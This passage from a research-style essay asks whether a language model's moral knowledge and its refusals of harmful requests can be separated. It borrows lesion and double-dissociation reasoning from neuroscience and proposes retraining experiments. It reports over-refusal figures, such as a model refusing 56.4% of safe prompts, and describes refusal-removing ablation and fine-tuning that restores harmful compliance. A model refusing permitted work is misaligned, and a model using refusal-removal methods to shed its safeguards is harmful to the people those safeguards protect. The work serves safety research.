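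Some of these conclusions rest on double dissociations. Lomber and Malhotra (2008) found that cooling one part of the auditory cortex in cats impaired their ability to locate sounds but not to tell sound patterns apart, and that cooling another part did the reverse. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described such results as the gold standard for showing that two regions have independent functions. In a commentary, Sumner and colleagues agreed that the evidence was strong, though they expected the full account to be more complicated.

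By the same reasoning, suppression in a language model can support the conclusion that the outputs are decoupled, and perhaps that they have different causes. Temporary inactivation is sometimes more informative than permanent damage. Monkeys have two brain structures that can trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Destroying either one causes only passing difficulties, while destroying both causes lasting ones, which suggests two independent pathways. But when researchers temporarily inactivated the superior colliculus and electrically stimulated the frontal eye field, they could trigger eye movements only about half the time, and the movements landed erratically. Bell and Bultitude propose that one structure can take over from the other, but only after a delay. The permanent lesions therefore showed what the brain could learn to do without, and it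 took temporary inactivation to show how it normally worked.

#### When silencing disrupts more than its target

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) demonstrated a limit to the reply in rats and songbirds. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. Injecting the drug muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats severely disrupted the sequence. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed performed it normally when tested 5 to 10 days later, without practising in between. One rat that underwent both procedures lost the skill under the drug but still had it 10 days after the lesion.

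In zebra finches, a brain region called Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds' songs degraded and resembled the babbling of very young birds. When they destroyed Nif, the birds began singing again two days later and sounded much as before. After damage to Nif on one side, activity in HVC dropped sharply, then returned to its old pattern over the next few days, apparently because neurons adjust to keep their activity at a normal level.

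Nif therefore did not contain the song. Silencing it had deprived HVC of input, which temporarily stopped HVC from working normally. Otchy and colleagues call a region like Nif *permissive*, because other regions need its activity to work normally but get no information from it that is essential to the task. A region that supplies such information is *instructive*.

*Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent interventions had different effects. Bell and Bultitude mention that people with permanent damage to the frontal eye fields are worse at suppressing eye movements, whereas temporarily disrupting the same area with magnetic pulses makes people better at it. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review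 of hearing research, deficits are usually most severe soon after a region stops working.

Permanent lesions can also mislead. As *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains, if an animal recovers from one, either the region was never directly involved or another region has compensated for its loss. A lesion can also cut fibres that only pass through the region. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, can cause the kind of antisocial conduct known as acquired sociopathy. Monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex was removed by suction reacted abnormally to frightening things and had trouble learning when rewards changed. Bell and Bultitude describe later experiments in which a toxin killed the area's cells but spared the passing fibres, and neither deficit appeared. A small cut aimed at the fibres reproduced both. With either suction or the toxin,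 though, the monkeys failed to lower their preference for a food after eating their fill of it, so that deficit did come from the area itself.

#### The same problem in a language model

Ablation can have similar off-target effects. If a researcher zeroes part of a network, the later layers receive activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may stop refusing for that reason alone. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the zeroed part produced the refusals.

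In one respect the problem is worse in a language model than in a brain, because the model's weights stay fixed and its later layers can't readjust unless someone trains them. The songbird brain region HVC returned to normal without practice. Some compensation in language models happens immediately, as McGrath and colleagues found, but it is usually incomplete. If refusals return after brief retraining with the ablated part still missing, that part may have only enabled refusals rather than produced them.

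This affects the three conclusions differently. Otchy and colleagues' result makes it risky to say *which* part causes a behaviour, but it is less of a problem for the claim that two behaviours have different causes. If silencing a region disrupts song and leaves other abilities intact, the disturbance must have reached something, perhaps further downstream, that song needs more than the other abilities do. Temporary inactivation is a poor guide to whether one thing can exist without another, since anyone who had seen only the muscimol experiments would have wrongly concluded that a zebra finch cannot sing without Nif.

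The rats could perform the skill without their motor cortex, but Otchy and colleagues note that rats need the motor cortex to learn it.

### Double dissociation without separate modules

Some psychologists doubt that double dissociations reveal separate systems, even when the damage is permanent. Plaut supported this view in 1995 with a network that read both concrete words, such as names of objects, and abstract ones. It had a direct pathway and a clean-up pathway, like the network in his earlier work on relearning, and every connection took part in reading both kinds of word.

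As Davies describes the experiment, deleting 20% of the connections from the spelling units to the intermediate units severely impaired reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Deleting 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more. The results differed because concrete words had more features of meaning and so benefited more from the clean-up pathway, while abstract words depended more on the direct one. Real patients show the same contrast. One could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

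The damage does not have to be in different places either. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a network to form the past tenses of English verbs, then trained it again with one of two handicaps. In one version, 80% of the connections were missing from the start. In the other, the training examples left out the regular ending 60% of the time, as if the network often failed to hear it.

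| Network | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Few connections | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often missing | 38% | 97% |

These handicaps acted during learning, so they resemble differences in a language model's training data more than they resemble ablation. A model that trained on few refusals and one that trained on little text about ethics might differ in this way without having separate systems for conduct and knowledge.

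Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, makes the objection with an everyday example. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another has the reverse problem. Nearly all of the digestive process is the same for both foods, so these people do not have a separate digestive system for each. Similarly, value knowledge and value-driven behaviour might share everything except a small final step.

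Chater also gives an example of back-up strategies. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can't write but can pick fruit with the left, while a person with injured legs can't pick fruit but can write sitting down. This is a problem for premise 4, because an ability can survive the loss of something it ordinarily depends on. A model might refuse by using its knowledge of values and, if it lost that knowledge, fall back on a list of suspicious words.

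#### Whether larger networks behave differently

Some researchers replied to the network simulations by arguing that such dissociations are a by-product of small network size. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained a network with only 16 hidden units on 224 regular patterns that followed one rule and 32 exceptions that followed another. Removing one connection caused errors on half of the exceptions and almost none of the regular patterns. Removing another caused errors on 41.5% of the regular patterns and none of the exceptions. In such a small network, a single connection can matter so much that it behaves like a module.

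They also found that retraining a small damaged network could create, destroy or reverse a dissociation. Networks with plenty of spare units always recovered completely, and the dissociations disappeared. A dissociation measured right after damage may therefore not survive retraining, even in a system where nobody has tried to hide anything.

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria found that damage to larger networks consistently harmed irregular items before regular ones, which is a single dissociation. Eliminating accidental double dissociations took tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly required. If this holds generally, a double dissociation is better evidence of separate parts in a large network than in a small one.

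Bullinaria did find an exception. Networks learn an item better if it is regular or frequent, and these two effects can oppose each other. When irregular items appeared roughly 30 times as often as regular ones, a network with 100 hidden units could produce a double dissociation if the amount and type of damage were carefully chosen. Value knowledge and refusals probably differ in frequency too, since ordinary text is full of moral judgements, whereas refusals of harmful requests come largely from a short period of later training.

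Language models are vastly larger than any of these networks, but they can still depend heavily on a few parts, as a small network does. Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of a chat model's verdict on whether a statement was true. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* calls it a paradox that models with so much redundancy can lose a specific ability when a small circuit fails.

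It's unclear how far language models divide into parts with separate functions. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that developers do not build in a division between command of grammar and the ability to use language for other purposes, though one might arise in training. Some models do have separate components, called "experts", and only a few of them process each token. But damage to an expert might have a narrow effect simply because the model sends it only certain tokens, as *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) acknowledges.

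Bullinaria sees no real conflict with Plaut's network. On this view, its two pathways contributed to the two kinds of word to different degrees, and the only dispute is whether to call them modules. That seems right, and it suggests a more careful conclusion about causes, which is that value knowledge and value-driven behaviour depend on some parts of the network to different degrees. A double dissociation can support this even if no part serves only one of them.

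#### Dissociation as evidence rather than proof

Davies accepts the counterexamples but thinks they refute a rule that neuropsychologists never relied on. No scientific observation entails the theory that explains it. Neuropsychologists infer separate systems from a double dissociation because that is often the best explanation, and network simulations are valuable because they add rival explanations to compare.

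Some comparisons can be made with numbers. If D is a double dissociation, T₂ the theory that there are two systems and T₁ the theory that there is one, Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(T₂ | D) / Pr(T₁ | D) = [Pr(D | T₂) / Pr(D | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)].

The last ratio is the odds on two systems before the evidence, and the ratio in the middle is how far the evidence should shift them. Plunkett and Bandelow (2006), whose work Davies discusses, provide one of the necessary figures. They trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest criterion, 126 copies had lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, while just one showed the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen copies form a double dissociation is therefore

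2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720),

or about 1.3 in a million. Suppose that a network with two separate routes would produce one 13 times in a million. A double dissociation would then multiply the odds on two systems by ten. If they had been 1 to 20, they would become 1 to 2, so a single system would still be more likely.

Applying the formula to unlearning reveals a problem separate from recovery. Plunkett and Bandelow's damage was random, but gradient difference explicitly trains a model to lose the forget set and keep the retain set. It may well produce a dissociation even in a network where the two capacities share nearly everything. Pr(D | T₁) is then no longer tiny, and the evidence shifts the odds much less. A dissociation is stronger evidence if the researchers chose the intervention without regard to what it would spare.

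Unlearning can also violate an assumption Davies calls *subtractivity*, that damage can remove or impair parts of a system but can't add new ones. Ablation roughly satisfies this assumption, but further training may not. Yang and colleagues found that after unlearning, neurons that had not previously lowered an answer's probability began to do so. A model with such additions is not simply the original minus one capacity. In another respect, language models suit the inference better than patients do, because a researcher can apply both interventions to copies of the same model, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients' minds had the same structure before their injuries.

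Suppose a mild intervention leaves a model with 90% of its value knowledge and 60% of its good conduct, and a severe one leaves 20% and 40%. Each seems to spare a different capacity, but the severe intervention did more harm to both, so the two capacities could depend on a single resource that the interventions depleted to different extents. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, explains that a comparison between interventions rules this out only if the model keeps more knowledge after one intervention than after the other, but less good conduct.

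Failing to find a double dissociation also would not settle whether two systems are separate. Separate systems can lie so close together in the brain that any injury damages both, and they might be similarly entangled in a network.

### Whether a suppressed value is still a value

If an intervention stops a model from behaving well but leaves the source of its good behaviour in the weights, whether the model still has the values is partly a philosophical question. The answer determines whether premise 1 describes a model that has knowledge but no values, or only one that has knowledge and behaves badly.

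On a *dispositional* view, valuing honesty means being disposed to tell the truth, notice lies and object to them under suitable conditions. Something can have a disposition without showing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped the box. On a *guidance* view, a person's values are whatever guides their actions now, so a principle that no longer affects anything they do is not one of their values.

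According to the dispositional view, a person who values honesty still values it under sedation, because she will act on it when she wakes up. The guidance view implies that she loses her values when the drug takes effect and regains them when it wears off, which is hard to believe. Its defenders can restrict it by saying that her values are whatever guides her when she acts.

An addict is a harder case, because he is awake and acting. He wants to stop, hates what the drug does to his family, and takes it anyway. On the dispositional view, he values his family's welfare, and the craving keeps him from acting on that value. The guidance view is partly compatible with this if the value still guides some of what he does, such as throwing his supply away or asking a friend to keep his money. If the value affected nothing, not even what he regretted, it would be lost on the guidance view. A defender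 of the dispositional view would still have to explain what the disposition consisted in.

An actor who plays a murderer says and does terrible things on stage, but his ordinary values guide the whole performance. If he found out that the knife was real, he would stop. Both views therefore agree that he has kept his values. An actor can also play a saint, which bears on premise 2 because it shows that good conduct in a particular setting need not come from good values.

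A model that has stopped refusing is not much like a sedated person, since it still answers questions. It is more like the addict if signs of the old values remain, for instance if it complies but adds warnings, or if its activations still push towards refusal. It is more like the actor if it behaves badly in a role and would drop the role if real harm were at stake. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" feature might suggest such a role, but a feature that makes a bad character prominent does not show that a better character still controls what the model does. Without that control, the model has not kept its values in the way the actor has.

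The return of a behavior after retraining does not by itself show that the model already had the underlying disposition, because fine-tuning changes the model. Unpacking a fragile glass from foam, by contrast, only removes what kept it from breaking. A person who could learn to value honesty in ten lessons doesn't value it already. On the dispositional view, it therefore matters whether retraining removed an obstacle to an existing disposition, which is recovery, or created a new disposition, which is new learning.

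Directional ablation of a model's activations is the clearest example of an obstacle, since the refusals return as soon as the editing stops. But even here, whether the model still has a disposition to refuse depends on what we count as the model. If the model is only the weights, it has a disposition to refuse, which the editing program blocks from outside. If the model includes the editing program, it has no such disposition, though it would acquire one if someone removed that program. The guidance view avoids this puzzle, because nothing guides the system towards refusing in either case.

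The dispositional view seems better overall, mainly because it explains how people keep their values when they are not acting on them. But the guidance view is more useful for predicting what an altered model will do if nobody retrains it.

The choice affects only premise 1. On the guidance view, a model that recognises harm but is no longer guided by it has knowledge without the corresponding values, so premise 1 supports the argument even if the conduct is recoverable. The guidance view doesn't help premise 2, because knowledge can exist without guiding or producing anything at the moment, just as a sleeping doctor still knows anatomy. Value knowledge that an intervention has only hidden is still knowledge, and it may still be what keeps the model's conduct good.

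## How to measure recovery in a value dissociation experiment

To test the argument from dissociation, an experiment has to show whether each of its two interventions removed a capacity or only hid it. In the conduct arm, researchers would take away a model's refusals of harmful requests and check that it still judges right and wrong as well as before. In the knowledge arm, they would take away its moral judgement and check that the refusals remain. They would then retrain both altered models and compare each with a model that never had the missing capacity.

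### Choosing the interventions and the scores

Directional ablation is a natural choice for the conduct arm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, applied it to the weights of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests, and their accuracy on 48 moral-judgement scenarios, before and after the ablation.

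| Model | Refusals | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

Ablating the refusal direction changed judgement in OLMo and Qwen no more than ablating random directions did. In Llama, it lowered judgement to 60.4%, while random ablations of the same size left judgement at about 74.7%, so the drop was specific to the refusal direction. Even at half strength, the ablation lowered Llama's judgement by 8 points, while the model's refusal rate stayed at 90%. OLMo and Qwen would therefore suit the conduct arm, but Llama would not.

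The knowledge arm has no equally good method, and neither intervention described here comes close to abolishing moral judgement. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* removed the ten attention heads it had identified as moral in each model. This eliminated 37–39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct in 400 scenarios, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. But the models used the same heads to judge whether something was rude or unwise, so removing them impairs evaluation in general. Removing a direction associated with moral words was more specific but much weaker. In seven of eight models, it reduced the preference for the morally better option by 2–11% and affected other judgements less or not at all.

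Both arms need the same two scores, preferably based on the same acts. A model that helps with tax fraud may have failed to recognise that request as wrong. Researchers can check by asking for help with the fraud in one conversation and asking whether the fraud is wrong in another. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used a similar check on unaltered models. It asked them to pick the option that best fitted a given value, then to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Even in scenarios where a model had first picked the right option, its accuracy fell by up to 10% when it answered in the role.

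The conduct score also has to include harmless requests. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on 2,400 examples drawn at random from a safety dataset. The trained model gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the prompts in one test, but it refused 56.4% of a set of safe prompts that sounded risky.

### A baseline for each arm

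For the conduct arm, the baseline should be a copy of the same base model trained on ordinary instruction data with every refusal removed. The base model without this training would be a poor comparison, because the altered model can already hold a conversation and might learn to refuse faster for that reason alone.

The two models also need the same pretraining, since pretraining can affect conduct. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), base models completed unsafe prompts 44% of the time after standard pretraining and 11% of the time after pretraining designed for safety. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which used a different test, the rate fell from 9.89% to 1.01% when the pretraining included reflections on safety. If the baseline had different pretraining, it would be impossible to tell what the later safety training had contributed.

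A baseline without moral knowledge would be much harder to produce. A copy of the model from early in pretraining would not work, because Reblitz-Richardson found that after only 1,000 training steps, the directions OLMo 3 uses for moral content already had a similarity of 0.869 to the final ones, where 1 means identical. Developers would have to filter moral judgements out of the pretraining text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with dangerous biology. But novels, news reports and arguments about almost anything contain moral judgements, so a thorough filter would also remove much other material. Using a small model or a narrow set of values would be more practical.

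### Controls on the damage and the retraining

Each arm also needs a random intervention of the same size, to show how much of the effect could come from damage in general. As far as possible, the random intervention should also harm general ability as much as the targeted one does, because changes of equal size may not do equal damage. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the roughly 1% of weights that mattered most across three languages in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million.

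Researchers should damage a copy of the never-trained baseline in the same random way and retrain it too. If damage alone makes that copy slow to learn, slow relearning in the altered model is not good evidence of removal.

The retraining itself has to meet several conditions:

- **No answers to the test items.** Deeb and Roger achieved this with unrelated facts. Moral judgements are less independent, so a model might practise questions about honesty and then answer questions about cruelty to animals. The baseline's improvement shows how much the practice taught.
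- **Equal answer length.** Because the length of answers affected how models responded to realignment in Rao and colleagues' experiments, the altered model and the baseline should train on the same answers, and researchers should count words as well as examples.
- **Several amounts of training.** A single stopping point can hide a late recovery. Researchers could test the models after 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 examples, and continue until the baseline has learned the task.
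- **Nothing from the intact model.** This excludes copied activations, which Guo and colleagues used, and the original model's refusal direction, which Chhabra and colleagues used. It should also exclude retraining answers written by the intact model, since a model can acquire abilities by copying another's outputs.

Recovery also depends on the method of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Guo and colleagues' 100 harmless examples, Llama complied with 75.4% of harmful requests when all its weights could change, but with only 2.4% under LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change. The number of training examples therefore means little unless both models are fine-tuned in the same way, ideally at several learning rates.

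Finally, the test needs a definition of full recovery. A survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), describes the Anamnesis Index, a measure in which a model has recovered once its accuracy is within a chosen margin of the original. An index near 1 suggests effective unlearning, while a much lower one suggests that information remains. Savings are essentially one minus this index. For refusals, full recovery could mean refusing at least 90% of harmful requests and at most 5% of harmless ones.

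### Why conduct is harder to test than a fact

Unlike dates, refusals are not independent of each other. A model that learns to refuse requests for help with burglary may also refuse requests for help with fraud, even if it had never refused anything before.

It may also need very few examples. Li and colleagues trained a base version of Qwen 3.5 on their own set of 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 similar but harmless ones. The model then gave unsafe answers to 2.55% of the prompts in one test, but to 26.2% of a set of jailbreak prompts. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found safer answers after adding 500 safety examples to ordinary instruction training. These examples were enough to change the models' behavior, but fewer might also have been enough. The jailbreak result also shows that the number needed depends on the test.

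One solution is to train both the altered model and the baseline on something unrelated to refusal, such as Tagade and colleagues' task of choosing between two summaries. If only the altered model starts refusing again, the refusals must have come from its earlier training. If neither does, the result is inconclusive, because the unrelated training may have failed to restore a capacity that was only suppressed.

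Another solution is to invent the values. Researchers could make up a community with several hundred arbitrary rules, such as bans on whistling near a well or selling blue cloth on a Tuesday. They would include text about it in a small model's pretraining, along with examples of an assistant that declines to help people break the rules. After the intervention, they would retrain the model on half of the rules and test it on the other half. The retraining could make the model refuse more often, but could not teach it which of the remaining acts the community forbids. The score would be

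Conduct score = refusal rate for forbidden acts − refusal rate for permitted acts.

A model that refuses everything, or refuses at random, would score zero. A never-trained baseline should stay near zero on the held-out rules however much it practised the others, so any clear gain in the altered model would be recovery. The same rules would supply independent items for the knowledge arm, and creating a baseline would only require leaving the invented text out of training. However, human values are more than a list of unconnected bans, so success with invented rules might not carry over to them.

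### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that the altered model in the conduct arm reaches the target for refusals after 20 examples, and the altered model in the knowledge arm reaches the target for moral judgement after 300. The table gives two possible baselines for each arm. Savings are the share of training that the altered model does not need.

| Arm | Altered model | Never-trained baseline | Savings |
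|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 20 examples | 25 examples | 0.20 |
| Conduct | 20 examples | 400 examples | 0.95 |
| Knowledge | 300 examples | 375 examples | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 300 examples | 6,000 examples | 0.95 |

The knowledge arm takes 15 times as many examples to recover as the conduct arm, but this may be because moral judgement takes longer to learn, rather than because the intervention removed more. Only the comparison within each arm indicates how much the altered model retained.

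If the baseline learns to refuse from 25 examples, the altered model's fast recovery is weak evidence of retention. It is not evidence of removal either, since a baseline that fast leaves the altered model little room to be faster. If repeated runs of the baseline needed 20 to 30 examples, savings would range from 0 to 0.33. With a baseline of 300 to 500 examples, savings would be between 0.93 and 0.96, so the conclusion would hardly depend on the run. Strong evidence of removal would be, for example, an altered model that needed 380 examples when the baseline needed 400, with no sign that damage had slowed the altered model's learning.

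Assuming that the baselines are slow enough for low savings to be informative, and that each intervention really spared the other capacity, the combinations would support the following:

| Conduct savings | Knowledge savings | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | In a finished model, each capacity can exist without the other. |
| Low | High | Knowledge can exist without the conduct, but the refusals in the knowledge arm may still depend on hidden knowledge. |
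| High | Low | Refusals can exist without the knowledge, but the model in the conduct arm may still have a hidden tendency to refuse. |
| High | High | What a model says about values and what it does can come apart, possibly because they have different causes. |

Showing that a model could know human values without any tendency to act on them requires low savings only in the conduct arm. The knowledge arm matters for the stronger claim that knowledge and conduct are separable in both directions.

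### The double dissociation index

Before any retraining, researchers can measure how cleanly two interventions separate two capacities. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define a double dissociation index,

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0).

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation targets, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops on the task that each should leave intact. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended drop. For example, if one ablation lowers a model's accuracy by 90 percentage points on refusal and 5 on judgement, and the other lowers it by 25 points on judgement and 10 on refusal, the index is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

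Saha and colleagues calculated this index for small recurrent networks of 256 units each, which process an input over many time steps. In one experiment, the networks received noisy information about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. No group of individual units produced a double dissociation. But when the researchers looked for combinations of units, they found one set whose removal cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%, and another whose removal had the reverse effect. The index averaged about 0.28 over ten networks.

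Other networks learned 11 tasks. For two tasks with nothing in common, the index in one type of network was 0 for individual units and 0.47 for combinations. For pairs of tasks that shared much of their computation, the index never exceeded about 0.05. Random combinations in the motion and colour networks scored about 0.001, so searching through many combinations does not alone explain the dissociations.

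The abstract also reports dissociations under ablation in language models, but the tests it refers to used neither ablation nor the index. They checked whether the sentences closest together in one part of a model's activations shared a grammatical structure, and whether those closest together in another part shared a meaning. This shows that the model represents structure and meaning separately, which is weaker evidence of a dissociation than if the model had lost one ability and kept the other.

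The index would need some adjustment for values. If a model gets 75% of moral judgements right and guessing would get 50%, an ablation that destroys its judgement lowers its accuracy by only about 25 points. Even a perfect dissociation from refusal would then score about 0.25. Dividing each drop by the largest possible drop would correct this.

A larger problem is that the index describes performance only during the ablation. Saha and colleagues set the chosen combinations to zero at every time step and left the weights alone, so both abilities would return as soon as the ablation stopped. An intervention that erased both abilities from the weights could have the same index. Researchers would therefore need to report savings for both arms as well as the index. They could also recalculate the index after each amount of retraining to see how long the dissociation lasts.

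### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have measured recovery in both arms for values. Reblitz-Richardson came closest in design, ablating refusal, testing moral judgement and comparing the result with random ablations. But that study covers only the conduct arm and does not appear to include a relearning test. Guo and colleagues retrained their models, but only to restore refusals and without a never-aligned baseline.

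Language models show double dissociations for other abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed 5% of the neurons in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and asked it how heat ages a rubber band. Without the neurons most important for language, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Without those most important for physical reasoning, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. These effects, too, were measured while the neurons were still zeroed. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) combines lesions with rehabilitation, but it studies aphasia.

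*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) studies moral reasoning and reports a "double dissociation" in three models. It found one direction in the activations that tracked whether an example appealed to rules or to consequences, and another that tracked a different property. The evidence is correlational and includes no loss of either ability, so this is not a double dissociation in the neuropsychological sense.

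Researchers could run the conduct arm now with OLMo 3. Its developer, Ai2, publishes the base model and versions from later stages of training, so a never-aligned baseline would require only instruction training without refusals. In Reblitz-Richardson's test, directional ablation eliminated the model's refusals and left its moral judgement essentially unchanged. However, OLMo refused only 57.5% of the harmful requests before ablation, so the target for recovery would have to be below 90%.
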